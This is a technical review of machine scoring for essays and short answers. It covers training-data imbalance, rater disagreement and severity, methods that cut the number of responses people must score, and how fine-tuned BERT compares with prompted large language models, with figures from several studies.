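To do better than predicting the commonest score for every response, a model needs enough examples of the other scores to tell them apart.

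Fussell, Mazrui and Holmes (2022), in *Machine learning for automated content analysis*, show this on a Cornell University physics survey that asked students how they know whether an experimental result is trustworthy. Two people marked whether each response contained certain ideas, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.85 or higher. Fussell and colleagues then trained a small neural network for each idea. The network received only which of 1,083 words occurred in the response, without their order or frequency.

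One idea was that a result should match what theory predicts, and 21 of the 100 test responses mentioned it. After training on 73 responses, the network found only 1.5 of those 21 on average. Its accuracy was still close to 0.80 because 79 responses didn't contain the idea. The other idea was that results should be consistent when people repeat an experiment, and 68 of the test responses mentioned it. The network marked nearly every response as containing this idea.

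Kappa consistently reached 0.6 with about 600 training responses. Fussell and colleagues recommend at least 80 to 100 examples of each idea. Based on how common the ideas were in the training data, a random sample of 600 responses would contain about 130 examples of the rarer idea, so 80 to 100 is better treated as a minimum than a target.

More examples of an idea did not always help. Fussell and colleagues compared a training set of 376 homework responses with one of 361 survey responses. The homework set was better for the idea of matching theory, with about 130 examples against 25, but worse for the idea of consistency, despite having about 310 examples against 190. Only about 70 homework responses lacked the idea of consistency, so the network had little evidence of what to exclude.

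One study concludes that a training set works best when about half of its responses contain the idea being scored. This is a reasonable working rule, but the evidence covers only two ideas and 100 test responses. The study's homework responses were also more than twice as long as its survey responses, which may have affected the results. BERT may need fewer examples than a network whose input is only a list of words.

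Real items can be much less balanced. The next table uses the share of essays with the top score for two traits on the two essay items Ormerod and colleagues studied. The last column uses 80 examples as a rough benchmark, although Fussell and colleagues derived that figure from a different kind of task.

| Item and trait | Essays with the top score | Expected in a random 500 | Essays to score to find 80 |
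|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1, elaboration | 0.7% | 3 or 4 | about 11,400 |
| Essay 1, organisation | 0.55% | about 3 | about 14,500 |
| Essay 2, elaboration | 3.75% | about 19 | about 2,100 |
| Essay 2, organisation | 5.35% | about 27 | about 1,500 |

Two items with 500 scored responses each can differ almost tenfold in how many examples of excellent work they provide. A random sample of 500 responses to essay 1 has about a 6 percent chance of containing no top score for organisation.

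QWK may not reveal poor accuracy on rare scores. Suppose a model matched the raters' elaboration scores on essay 1, except that it gave a 3 to every response they gave a 4. Its QWK would still be 0.996, because only 0.7 percent of responses earned a 4 and each miss is by one point. Errors on rare scores lower QWK substantially only when those scores account for most of the variation, as on an item where 95 percent of responses earn 0. A programme should therefore check agreement separately at each score, using a test set with enough responses at the rare scores.

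Morris, Holmes and colleagues (2024) describe the winning entry in a 2023 scoring challenge for NAEP mathematics items in *Automated Scoring of Constructed Response Items in Math Assessment*. They had about 25,000 responses for each of ten items, and most of the responses had the lowest score. To address this imbalance, they changed the training data in two ways.

1. They trained a simple word-based classifier to recognise responses that were almost certain to deserve the lowest score. These responses received that score automatically, and the main model never saw them. On one item, this removed 78 percent of the lowest-scoring responses and about 1 percent of the better ones.
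2. For some items, they used a language model to paraphrase higher-scoring responses, up to eight times each. The paraphrases came out with tidier spelling than the students' own writing, so Morris and colleagues put a spelling mistake into half of them and changed half to lower case.

This left the main model with more hard-to-score responses, which randomly removing low scores would not have done. The drawback is that about 1 in 100 of the better responses automatically gets the lowest score.

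Morris and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa separately for each item and averaged the predictions of five models. On the challenge's test set, average QWK was 0.945, against 0.965 between human raters. Nine items met the challenge's standard of coming within 0.05 of human-human agreement. Item 6 missed it, with a QWK of 0.841 against 0.928 between human raters.

Morris and colleagues blame item 6's result partly on imbalance, since fewer than 1,000 of its responses had the higher scores. But item 3 had a similar shortage and came within 0.02 of the raters. Morris and colleagues also report that filtering "markedly improved" the models but don't give results with and without it on the same data, so the size of the gain is unclear. Bexte and colleagues' comparison of balanced and random samples is better evidence that balance matters, though it covered only small training sets.

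### What makes raters disagree

Scoring on item 6 may also have been inconsistent. Raters judged a response partly by the student's answers to other parts of the item, and Morris and colleagues found that raters marked "1:2" in one such part correct about half the time. They attribute this example to item 4 in one place and to item 6 in another. The model cannot learn which score is right when raters score the same answer differently.

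On one ePIRLS item, Shin and colleagues found that 48 students who took the test in English in Dubai gave the same answer, "she kept working hard as a general doctor". Raters gave 33 of them partial credit, as the scoring guide required, and 15 full credit. A model that sees only the text must give all 48 the same score, so it can match the raters on at most 33 (69 percent), even if it applies the guide correctly every time. A programme can easily look for such cases by sorting the scored responses and comparing the scores of identical ones.

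Raters find some answers harder to agree on than others. In *Determinants of grader agreement*, Padó and Padó (2021) analysed six collections of short answers that two people had scored independently. To compare collections with different scales, they counted a disagreement only when the two scores differed by at least half the available points. The lengths in the table are medians from Horbach and Zesch, counted in words and punctuation marks.

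| Collection | Typical answer length | Answers on which raters disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Powergrading (US immigration test items) | 3 | 4% |
| ASAP short answers | 49 | 10% |
| CREG (reading items for learners of German) | 10 | 14% |
| CREE (reading items for learners of English) | 22 | 14% |
| ASAP-DE (German versions of three ASAP items) | 33 | 17% |
| CSSAG (a German programming course) | 24 | 23% |

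The ASAP answers are the longest, but raters disagreed on a smaller share of them than in most other collections. A testing company's trained raters scored them using standard rubrics, while teachers, researchers or assistants scored the other collections. The definition of disagreement also lowers ASAP's rate somewhat, because a one-point difference doesn't count on its items with four possible scores.

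Within collections, the odds that raters agreed were about a third lower for answers one standard deviation longer than average. On an item where raters disagree on 10 percent of average-length answers, they would disagree on about 14 percent of these longer answers.

Raters agreed more on correct answers than on incorrect ones. Padó and Padó suggest this is because raters can compare a correct answer with the rubric or a model answer, but have no such reference for the many ways to be wrong. The difference was smaller on more demanding items, where students have to explain or argue and several different answers can be acceptable.

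Many disagreements came from cases that the scoring instructions didn't settle. One immigration item asked for a reason the first colonists came to America, and someone answered "gold". The accepted answers included "economic opportunity", which may or may not cover it. A German reading item asked for three requirements from a job advertisement. A student gave two correct ones, but the scale offered only right or wrong, so one rater accepted the answer and the other rejected it. The raters could probably have agreed if the scale had allowed partial credit.

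Raters did not agree significantly more often on answers that resembled one another. If two raters consistently apply different rules to 50 similar answers, they will disagree on all 50. Varied answers therefore mainly make scoring harder for the model, while an unclear rubric makes it harder for both the model and the raters.

Rater errors harm a model more when they follow a pattern. Random mistakes partly cancel out across the training set, but the model learns any bias the raters share, such as favouring long answers.

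### 50,000 quick scores against 2,000 careful ones

Testing companies usually have far more single-scored responses than double-scored ones, so they need to know whether more training data can make up for lower-quality scores. Ormerod and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with the same two essay items. For each item, they trained one BERT model on about 50,000 single-scored essays and another on about 2,000 double-scored essays, then tested both on about 480 other double-scored essays. The last column of the table shows a third model, trained on the single-scored set first and then on the double-scored set.

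| QWK by item and trait | Two raters | BERT, single-scored | BERT, double-scored | BERT, single then double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1, elaboration | 0.760 | 0.821 | 0.806 | 0.811 |
| Essay 1, organisation | 0.828 | 0.741 | 0.789 | 0.798 |
| Essay 1, conventions | 0.745 | 0.573 | 0.807 | 0.767 |
| Essay 2, elaboration | 0.825 | 0.774 | 0.791 | 0.811 |
| Essay 2, organisation | 0.840 | 0.731 | 0.791 | 0.829 |
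| Essay 2, conventions | 0.756 | 0.557 | 0.798 | 0.773 |

For elaboration, BERT gave similar results with the two kinds of training data, although one set had 50,000 essays and the other 2,000. For conventions, it did much worse with the larger set. The feature-based engine showed a similar drop on conventions, so the cause isn't specific to BERT. The recurrent network, which had no pre-training, did better with the larger set on every trait, probably because 2,000 essays were too few for it to learn from.

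The result is weaker evidence for double-scoring than it looks, because the two sets differed in more than the number of raters. The single-scored essays came from an earlier period, when people scored every response, and the raters may have worked to a different standard. On conventions, which is scored from 0 to 2, the single-scored essays averaged 1.61 on essay 1 and 1.69 on essay 2, while the double-scored test essays averaged 1.47 and 1.54. The experiment can't separate the loss due to individual raters' mistakes from the loss due to any change of standard.

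A more generous standard can be at most part of the explanation. The raters' averages on conventions differed by about 0.2 standard deviations, but the SMD of the models trained on single-scored essays was 0.53 on both items. Imbalanced scores may have added to the problem, since more than 70 percent of the single-scored essays had the top score for conventions, which would encourage a model to give that score too often. On essay 1, the two sets had almost the same average for organisation, but QWK was 0.05 lower with the single-scored data. That could reflect more rater error, or raters who read the rubric differently without being more generous overall. Having today's raters re-score a few hundred of the older essays would help to separate these explanations.

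Training on the single-scored set first and then on the double-scored set gave mixed results. Compared with training on double-scored data alone, it raised QWK for essay 2 by 0.02 on elaboration and 0.04 on organisation, and for essay 1 by less than 0.01 on both traits. It lowered QWK on conventions by 0.04 on one essay and 0.025 on the other. Ormerod and colleagues suspect that the long first stage made BERT forget some of what it had learned about correct English in pre-training. Lingering generosity in scoring seems an unlikely cause, since the SMD on conventions had fallen below 0.05 for both essays.

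The experiment also compares very different amounts of human work: about 50,000 readings against a little over 4,000. A programme choosing how to spend a fixed budget faces a different question, and a simple calculation suggests an answer. Let u be the variance in true scores that the model can't predict from the text, and e the error variance of one rater. In a simple regression model, the error that comes from having a limited training sample is roughly proportional to the unexplained variance in the training scores divided by the number of responses. With R readings to spend, that gives

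- single-scoring R responses: (u + e) / R;
- double-scoring R/2 responses and averaging the two scores: (u + e/2) / (R/2) = (2u + e) / R.

Single-scoring has the smaller error whenever u is above zero. With the values from the earlier PRMSE example, u = 0.22 and e = 0.13, the numerator is 0.35 for single-scoring and 0.57 for double-scoring. Even if a second reading removed all rater error, the double-scoring numerator would still be 0.44.

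This calculation assumes that the raters' errors are random and that the same raters apply the same standard throughout, which probably wasn't true of Ormerod and colleagues' two sets. It also applies only roughly to fine-tuned BERT. Still, it suggests that for new items, most of the training budget should go to scoring more responses once each. The test set still needs double-scoring to compute PRMSE.

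### Adjusting for severe and lenient raters

Some raters are consistently stricter than others. If a strict rater reads most of the essays about one topic, the scoring model may learn to give essays on that topic lower scores. A statistical model can estimate each rater's severity and adjust the scores for it before training.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out a common choice, the many-facet Rasch model:

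log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ.

Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives a response a score of k, θ is the test taker's ability, δ is the item's difficulty, λ is the rater's severity and τₖ is how hard it is to reach score k from the score below.

Suppose a student answers the condensation item with "condensation" and θ − δ − τ₁ = 0.4. For a lenient rater with λ = −0.6, the right-hand side is 1.0, so the odds of a 1 over a 0 are e¹ = 2.7 to 1, or a 73 percent chance of getting the point, ignoring the small chance of a 2. For a strict rater with λ = 0.6, the right-hand side is −0.2 and the chance is 45 percent. In an unadjusted training set, the same answer would be labeled 1 or 0 depending largely on who read it.

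Uto and Okano (2021), in *Learning Automated Essay Scoring Models Using Item-Response-Theory-Based Scores*, apply this idea to machine scoring. They first fit a model of this family to the raters' scores to get an estimate for each essay that accounts for who scored it, then train the scoring model on those estimates instead of the raw scores. According to a summary of Uto's wider project, *Robust automated essay scoring method*, this is necessary because usually only a few raters from a larger group score each essay, so its average depends partly on which raters it got.

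The adjustment needs data that link the raters. If one rater's essays have a low average score, the rater may be strict or the essays may be weak. The model can separate these explanations only if raters share some essays or each rater gets a random selection. The model couldn't estimate the change of standard in Ormerod and colleagues' data unless some essays had scores from both periods.

Severity can also change while a rater works. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the usual models assume a rater is equally severe toward every test taker and unaffected by the order of the responses. A rater who becomes stricter after reading a run of excellent essays violates both assumptions. Models that allow for such changes estimate more parameters, so they need more scores per rater. No model of this type can detect an error that all the raters share, because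 these models estimate severity by comparing raters with one another.

### When the model doesn't suit the item

A poor result on an item may also come from the choice of model or training method. Morris and colleagues trained DeBERTa on the ten NAEP items twice, once treating scores as categories and once as points on a scale. QWK on item 5 was 0.780 with categories and 0.903 with a scale, but on item 6 it was 0.815 with categories and 0.687 with a scale. A developer who had tried only the scale would have greatly underestimated how suitable item 6 was for machine scoring.

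Another entrant in the same challenge, C. Zopluoglu of the University of Oregon, tried 18 pre-trained models on each of the ten items. According to *IES Math AS Challenge 2Pager*, a summary of the entries, different models worked best for different items. Math-RoBERTa was the best model most often, on four items.

It is worth trying several models before giving up on an item, as long as the programme does not use the test set to choose among them.

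## Methods that reduce the number of scored responses an item needs

When a testing programme introduces a new item, it usually has scored responses to older items and many unscored responses to the new one. Most methods for saving rater time use one or the other.

### One model for many items

A pooled model has to know which item it is scoring, because each item's rubric rewards different content.

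Fernandez, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Scoring for Reading Comprehension via In-context BERT Tuning*, put this information into BERT's input. Their model won the grand prize in a NAEP scoring challenge with 20 reading items from grades 4 and 8. For each response, BERT received:

- the response itself;
- the reading passage, which averaged 657 words and was too long for BERT, so a second BERT model with fixed weights first condensed it into one or more vectors;
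- the text of the item and its possible scores;
- other responses to the same item, drawn at random from the training set, with their scores written as words from "poor" to "excellent".

The lowest score on every item was 1, but the highest was 2, 3 or 4, depending on the item. Fernandez and colleagues therefore blocked the outputs for scores that an item didn't allow before they computed the softmax. For example, if the outputs for scores 1 to 4 are 0.5, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2 on an item with a maximum of 2, only the first two count, and their probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73. When scoring a new response, the program drew eight different sets of examples and averaged the resulting probabilities.

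| Model | Average QWK |
|---|---|
| Separate BERT per item, response only | 0.828 |
| Separate BERT per item, with passage and item text | 0.828 |
| Separate BERT per item, with scored examples as well | 0.833 |
| Pooled BERT with a separate output layer per item | 0.833 |
| Pooled BERT with passage, item text and scored examples | 0.841 |
| Two raters | 0.878 |

The winning model beat separate models by 0.013 in QWK. Most of the gain came from eight pairs of items in which grade 4 and grade 8 students answered the same question about the same passage. QWK rose by 0.013 to 0.014 on these 16 items, but by only 0.001 on the unpaired grade 4 items and 0.008 on the unpaired grade 8 items. Pooling probably helped the paired items mainly by giving the model about twice as many responses to each question.

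The challenge supplied more than 18,000 scored responses per item, of which Fernandez and colleagues used about 11,000 for training in each round of cross-validation. Their results therefore show that pooling can raise QWK a little when data are plentiful, but not how far it reduces the number of scored responses an item needs. Pooling does reduce storage, since a programme keeps one model instead of 20.

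Choi and colleagues tested pooling with much less data, comparing one model trained on all eight ASAP essay items with a separate model for each. The pooled model did better with 16 or 32 essays per item. Above 64, the separate models did better, and at 128 the pooled model's QWK was about 0.04 lower although it had eight times as many essays. When there are very few essays, an essay on any subject probably helps the model learn what good writing looks like, but with more, the differences between items start to hurt its scoring. The pooled model received only the essay, without the item text or scored examples, and adding these might have kept pooling useful with more essays per item.

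### Moving a model to a new item

Pooling would save the most scored responses if the model could score an item without any scored responses to it. Condor, Litster and Pardos (2021), in *Automatic short answer grading with SBERT on out-of-sample questions*, tested this with 5,550 responses to 33 algebra items, scored from 0 to 4. They used Sentence-BERT without fine-tuning to convert each response into a vector, then trained a classifier on the vectors. Many of the items shared a context with others, such as a graph of oil production. The table gives accuracy averaged over two types of classifier and eight versions of the input.

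| Test responses | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commonest score |
|---|---|---|
| To items in the training data | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| To an item left out of training | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| To a whole group of items left out of training | 0.33 | 0.31 |

On new items, the classifiers did hardly better than a program that ignores the responses. Adding the item's text, context and rubric to the input helped somewhat, but the best Sentence-BERT result on a left-out item was only 0.42. Fine-tuning might have raised these figures, though Fernandez and colleagues also suspected that their model would do poorly on new items.

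A programme can instead train a model on the older item first and then on a few responses to the new one. Bexte and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 answers to one ASAP short-answer item and then continued training on 5 to 50 answers to another, for every pairing of the ten items. QWK, averaged over the training sizes, rose by up to 0.3 compared with training on the new item's answers alone. The similarity method gained less, although researchers had often assumed that it would transfer better.

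The largest gains mostly came when both items belonged to the same subject group (science, biology or English). Training first on a biology item consistently lowered QWK on English items, but training first on an English item did not have this effect on biology items. A developer could check for a harmful pairing by training with and without the first item and comparing the two models on the validation set, though this would be nearly useless with only four validation answers, as in this experiment.

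The gain of 0.3 also started from a low base, because BERT does badly with 5 to 50 answers. Some of the gain probably came from the extra training updates that 1,000 answers allow. The experiment doesn't show how much of it would remain with 200 or 300 answers to the new item, which is closer to what a testing programme would score.

*Reducing the Cost* (2024) uses key phrases, the expressions an answer should contain to earn points, to get around the differences between rubrics. For the condensation item, these might be "water in the air" and "cooled into liquid". The model first trains on older items, with each item's key phrases alongside the answers, and then on the new item. It can learn from the older items how to compare an answer with a list of phrases, a skill that applies to any item. The method raised accuracy significantly, especially when the new item had few scored answers.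 Unlike in the Japanese experiment, raters don't have to mark phrases in every answer, because the key phrases describe the item.

### Choosing which responses people score

If 40 students write that the ice leaked through the glass, the fortieth answer teaches the model almost nothing. Active learning tries to spend rater time on more informative responses:

1. Raters score a small random set of responses.
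2. The developer trains a model on them and runs it on the unscored responses.
3. Raters score the responses about which the model is least certain, such as one with probabilities of 0.48 for a score of 1 and 0.47 for a score of 2.
4. The developer retrains the model and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

Firoozi, Mohammadi and Gierl (2023), in *Using Active Learning Methods to Strategically Select Essays for Automated Scoring*, selected essays by uncertainty, by a topological method and by a hybrid of the two. They reached 95 percent of the full-data QWK with 1.8 to 5.1 percent of the ASAP essays, or roughly 30 to 90 essays for an item with 1,800. Those percentages exclude the half of the scored essays they used to fine-tune BERT before selection began, which amounts to hundreds of additional scores. They didn't compare their methods with random selection, which might have done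 nearly as well.

In *When Does Active Learning Actually Help?* (2025), Barber, Hemenway and Wolfe, from the testing company Pearson, fine-tuned DeBERTa on eight items from a school test used in several US states. They compared random selection with four active-learning methods, one of which used a large language model to rate how hard each response would be to score. The table gives the QWK for random selection and for the best of the four methods at each training-set size.

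| Training responses | Raters agree well: random | Raters agree well: best active method | Raters agree poorly: random | Raters agree poorly: best active method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 128 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 192 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 256 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 384 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

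Barber and colleagues conclude that active learning helps modestly on items where raters agree less than 60 percent of the time. The evidence for even this is weak. The only large gain in QWK is 0.06, at 64 responses, and random selection beat all four active learning methods at 192. Random selection's QWK fell from 0.76 to 0.73 between 192 and 256 responses, so differences of 0.03 can arise by chance. However, Barber and colleagues chose the training settings by testing them with random selection, which may have put the active learning methods at a disadvantage.

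They found tuning those settings more useful. For each training size, they tried 40 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). When training responses were chosen at random, the tuned models' QWK averaged 0.77 over all eight items with 32 responses, 0.81 with 192 and 0.82 with 1,024. Tuning takes computing time instead of rater time, so it is an attractive first step. But the paper gives no results for untuned models, so readers can't tell how much of this performance was due to tuning and how much to DeBERTa or to items that were easy to score.

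The training sizes also leave out the 500 other scored responses that Barber and colleagues used to tune each model, so a model "trained on 32 responses" needed 532. Its QWK is probably somewhat too high, because they measured it on the same 500 responses.

Active learning can't reduce the size of the test set. It deliberately selects unusual responses, so agreement on them is weak evidence of agreement on ordinary responses, and raters have to score a separate random sample for testing.

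### Fifteen scores and a reference answer

Selecting answers carefully might matter more when there are very few of them. Desmarais, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2025), in *Short answer grading with sentence similarity and a few given grades*, use only 15 scored answers per item and no fine-tuning. A pre-trained language model turns each student's answer and a reference answer into vectors, and the program measures how similar they are. It sorts the answers by similarity and picks 15 at even intervals for the teacher to score. The predicted score of any other answer is a weighted average of those 15 scores, with far more weight on answers of nearly the same similarity:

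score(s) = Σ wᵢhᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−(s − sᵢ)² / 2σ²).

Here s is the new answer's similarity to the reference answer, sᵢ and hᵢ are the similarity and human score of scored answer i, and σ is 0.046. Suppose a new answer to the condensation item has a similarity of 0.80, and the scored answers include one at 0.85 with 2 points, one at 0.76 with 1 point and one at 0.60 with 0 points. Their weights are 0.55, 0.69 and almost 0, so the predicted score, which is the weighted average of the human scores, is 1.45.

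The method had a typical error of 0.717 points on 2,273 answers to 80 items from a university computer science course, with each answer scored from 0 to 5. An earlier fine-tuned BERT model had an error of 0.732, but the new method's correlation with the human scores was much lower, at 0.55 against 0.78. Desmarais and colleagues consider correlation unreliable on this data because nearly all answers to many items received full marks. This also makes the error, their preferred measure, less informative, since a program that gave every answer close to 5 would have a small error on those items too. The method is better suited to helping a teacher with a large class, which is the use they propose, than to a test that has to tell students apart.

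### Training on the model's own scores

Unscored responses to a new item are easy to collect, and Choi and colleagues used them to enlarge very small training sets. They combined three techniques and tested them on the ASAP essays.

The first method adds a second stage of fine-tuning after the ordinary one. It freezes the model, adds new weights to its attention layers, and trains only these weights. It repeats this training several times, each time putting more emphasis on a different trait, and keeps the version that does best on the validation set.

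Score alignment stretches regression outputs toward the ends of the scale, based on the human and predicted scores for the top and bottom 5 percent of the validation set. Suppose the best validation essays average 0.95 from human scorers and 0.80 from the model, and the worst average 0.05 and 0.20. If the outputs for new essays run from 0.20 to 0.80, the program stretches them to run from 0.05 to 0.95, so an output of 0.72 becomes 0.83. On the condensation item's scale of 0 to 2, that raises the rounded score from 1 (1.44) to 2 (1.66).

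Self-training uses the unscored essays in four steps:

1. The model scores each unscored essay ten times, with a different random tenth of its internal values switched off each time. If the ten scores vary widely, the model is uncertain.
2. The program sorts the essays into eight bands by predicted score and keeps the 32 most certain in each, 256 in all.
3. It adds these essays to the training set with their predicted scores, as if raters had given them.
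4. The developer trains a new model from the beginning on the enlarged set.

The bands matter because the model's most certain scores may cluster at a few values. Choosing by certainty also removed many wrong scores, as the model's QWK with the raters was about 0.28 lower on the 256 most uncertain essays than on the selected ones.

| Version, with 32 training essays per item | Average QWK |
|---|---|
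| Basic model | 0.599 |
| With second-stage fine-tuning | 0.607 |
| With self-training | 0.615 |
| With score alignment | 0.638 |
| With all three | 0.653 |

Score alignment, the simplest of the three techniques, produced the largest gain. This fits Nguyen's learning curves, where models trained on 50 ELLIPSE essays ranked essays fairly well but often gave them the wrong score. The gain from second-stage fine-tuning was too small to distinguish from chance. On item 8, which has the fewest and longest essays, using all three techniques together lowered QWK from 0.582 to 0.571.

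Choi and colleagues got higher figures by also keeping the best of five training runs and averaging four models. QWK then rose from 0.494 to 0.627 with 16 training essays, from 0.599 to 0.675 with 32, and from 0.675 to 0.718 with 128. The last figure nearly matches the 0.720 of the basic model trained on about 1,000 essays. These additions also raised QWK to 0.744 for the model trained on 1,000 essays without self-training, so they only narrowed the gap between small and large training sets.

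Score alignment stretches the model's outputs according to the highest and lowest in the batch, so the same essay could get a different score if it were scored alongside different essays. A testing programme also has to run the model on the whole batch before it can report any score. It could avoid both problems by fixing the limits in advance from a large sample of responses. Self-training can only reinforce what the model has already learned, so if the model confidently scores long essays too high, those scores go into the new training set.

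### Artificial responses

A language model can also write the missing responses. Nguyen fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights on real learners' essays with their errors marked, so that it could write an essay for a given item at a given score. Without such marking, generated essays tend to have too few errors to resemble learners' writing. Nguyen then removed the marks from the generated essays but kept the errors, trained BERT on these essays, and tested it on real ones.

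| Training set | FCE | Write & Improve | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 artificial essays | 0.158 | 0.366 | 0.512 |
| 100 artificial essays | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.537 |
| 200 artificial essays | 0.420 | 0.663 | 0.562 |
| 200 real essays | 0.456 | 0.755 | 0.627 |
| 1,725 (FCE), 3,480 (W&I) or 2,000 (ELLIPSE) artificial essays | 0.511 | 0.821 | 0.612 |

Training on real essays gave a higher QWK than training on the same number of artificial ones, at every training-set size and in every collection. On ELLIPSE, 200 real essays gave a higher QWK than 2,000 artificial ones, which often repeated the same sentence and overused some kinds of error. Artificial essays did best on Write & Improve, where training on 3,480 of them gave a QWK within 0.012 of that from the same number of real ones.

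The artificial essays did not reduce the number of responses that needed scoring, because Nguyen trained each essay generator on the full set of scored essays. A programme with 3,480 scored essays can train BERT on them directly. The method would be useful if a generator trained on older items could write convincing responses to a new one, or if a few hundred real essays were enough to train it, but Nguyen tested neither. Nguyen also replaced real essays with artificial ones, while a programme would more likely add artificial essays to the real ones it has. Nguyen cites earlier work in which adding artificial essays to a small set of real ones gave, in some settings, nearly the same accuracy as training on the full set of real essays.

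An artificial essay must also match the score assigned to it. If the generator writes a "3" that raters would score as a 2, the essay adds an error to the training data. To check for this, Wolfe and Barber (2026), in *Calibrating Generative AI to Produce Realistic Essays for Data Augmentation*, had raters score simulated versions of student essays that a language model wrote using three prompting methods. The method they call "predict next" led to the highest agreement between raters, and was among the best at preserving the quality of the original essay and producing realistic text. A check like this takes rater time, though a programme might need to do it only once for each type of item.

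### When a method saves rater time

Suppose a response to the condensation item takes one minute to read. Under an ordinary plan, raters score 800 training responses and 200 validation responses once each, and 500 test responses twice. That makes 2,000 readings, or about 33 hours. The table compares this plan with plans based on the training and validation sets of Choi and colleagues.

| Plan | Training and validation readings | Test readings | Total hours |
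|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: 800 training, 200 validation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 128 training, 128 validation, random | 256 | 1,000 | 21 |
| 32 training, 32 validation, random | 64 | 1,000 | 18 |
| 128 training, 128 validation, balanced, 5% of responses earn full credit | about 1,700 | 1,000 | 45 |

Cutting the training and validation responses by 74 percent cuts the total work by only 37 percent, because the test set stays the same. At one minute per reading, going from 128 to 32 training responses saves another three hours, but in the ASAP experiment it lowered QWK from 0.718 to 0.675. That saving isn't worth the lower QWK unless each response takes much longer to read. At ten minutes per reading, the same reduction saves 32 hours.

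The last row shows that a programme can lose the saving if it balances its samples by score, as Choi and colleagues did. With three possible scores, a balanced set of 256 responses needs about 85 with full credit, and raters have to read about 1,700 responses to find them. A programme that has read 1,700 responses would do better to train on all of them. Training on random samples avoids the extra reading but would probably give a lower QWK than in the experiment.

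If people check 10 percent of the machine's scores, the ordinary plan takes fewer readings than scoring everything by hand once an item has more than about 2,060 responses. With 128 training and 128 validation responses, the threshold falls to about 1,310. A method that needed no training or validation responses would lower it only to about 1,060, because people would still have to score the test set. Using the smaller training and validation sets therefore changes whether machine scoring takes fewer readings only for items with roughly 1,300 to 2,100 responses.

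For an item with 50,000 responses, the 10 percent check takes 4,850 readings, so the 744 readings saved in training are about 11 percent of the total of 6,850. If a programme introduces 50 new items at once, it saves 620 hours of reading, or about $7,400 to $9,300 at $12 to $15 an hour. From that it would have to subtract the cost of the extra development work, and of a larger test set if it wants 1,000 double-scored responses per item to calculate PRMSE.

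## Fine-tuned BERT compared with prompted large language models

A developer can also skip training on the item and give a general-purpose large language model, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude, a prompt with written instructions for scoring responses. For the condensation item, the prompt would contain the item, the two-point rubric, perhaps a few scored responses, the new response and a request for a single number from 0 to 2. The model's weights don't change, so it relies only on the prompt and its original training. Researchers call a prompt with no scored responses zero-shot and one with a few few-shot.

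In the comparisons published so far, fine-tuned BERT is generally more accurate than prompted large language models on items with several hundred scored responses, while prompting tends to do better on items with very few. If prompting matched BERT's accuracy, raters could stop scoring hundreds of training responses for every item.

### GPT-3.5 and BERT in 2023

In an early comparison, *Fine-tuning ChatGPT for Automatic Scoring*, Latif and Zhai (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 instead of prompting it. They trained it and BERT on the same scored responses to six science items, with 1,144 to 1,428 training responses per item. Average accuracy was about 0.92 for GPT-3.5 and 0.84 for BERT. A larger model can evidently learn more from the same scored responses, but GPT-3.5 needed as many of them as BERT did. According to *Inside the Scorer* (2026), the large language models that score tests such as the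 Duolingo English Test are typically fine-tuned.

In *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting*, Walsh, Mamidanna and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning on older items could help a model make better use of scored responses in a prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 148 examples from 42 tutoring lessons, then had it identify the concepts shown in each answer from three other lessons. Fine-tuning raised F1, which combines the share of the right concepts the model finds with the share of its identified concepts that are correct, from 0.68 to 0.73.

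However, accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.79. Before fine-tuning, the model found only 55 percent of the concepts that experts had credited, but 94 percent of the credits it gave were correct. After fine-tuning, it found 74 percent of those concepts, and 75 percent of its credits were correct. Much of the gain therefore came from giving credit more often.

The same training helped Llama 3.1 less. Llama 3.1 is a model with 8 billion weights that anyone can download. Its F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.41, and reached 0.65 only when Walsh and colleagues added about 1,000 artificial examples, which cost 45 cents to generate.

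### Ten examples or 669 students' answers

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (May 2026) is the most direct comparison of prompted models with fine-tuned BERT. Its two Hebrew biology items ask how carbon monoxide from cigarettes and a shortage of red blood cells make exercise harder. The rubric has ten yes-or-no categories, such as whether the answer mentions a change in energy production.

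The training data were answers from 669 students at 25 high schools. One expert scored most of them. A second expert independently scored 130, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.89 to 0.98, depending on the category. The researchers fine-tuned a Hebrew version of BERT separately for each category of each item. They also wrote a prompt for each category, with scoring instructions, five answers that met the category and five that didn't. They ran each prompt three times on every answer with GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and used the majority result.

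The test set came from 152 students who took the same items two years later. The table shows the average number of categories, out of ten, on which each rater or model differed from the first expert. Each cell lists the smoking item first and the anaemia item second. The averages give equal weight to every level of answer quality.

| | All answers | 0–1 categories correct | 4–7 correct | 9–10 correct |
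|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.06 / 0.19 | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.79 / 0.88 | 0.17 / 0.34 | 1.19 / 1.26 | 0.72 / 1.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 10 examples | 0.91 / 3.86 | 0.60 / 5.24 | 1.37 / 3.95 | 0.30 / 1.97 |
| GPT-4o, 10 examples | 1.40 / 1.38 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 2.33 / 2.54 | 0.51 / 0.44 |
| GPT-5.2, 10 examples | 1.66 / 1.42 | 1.00 / 0.81 | 2.59 / 2.51 | 0.38 / 0.36 |
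| GPT-4o, 2 examples | 1.89 / 2.01 | 0.85 / 1.18 | 3.07 / 3.12 | 0.21 / 0.41 |

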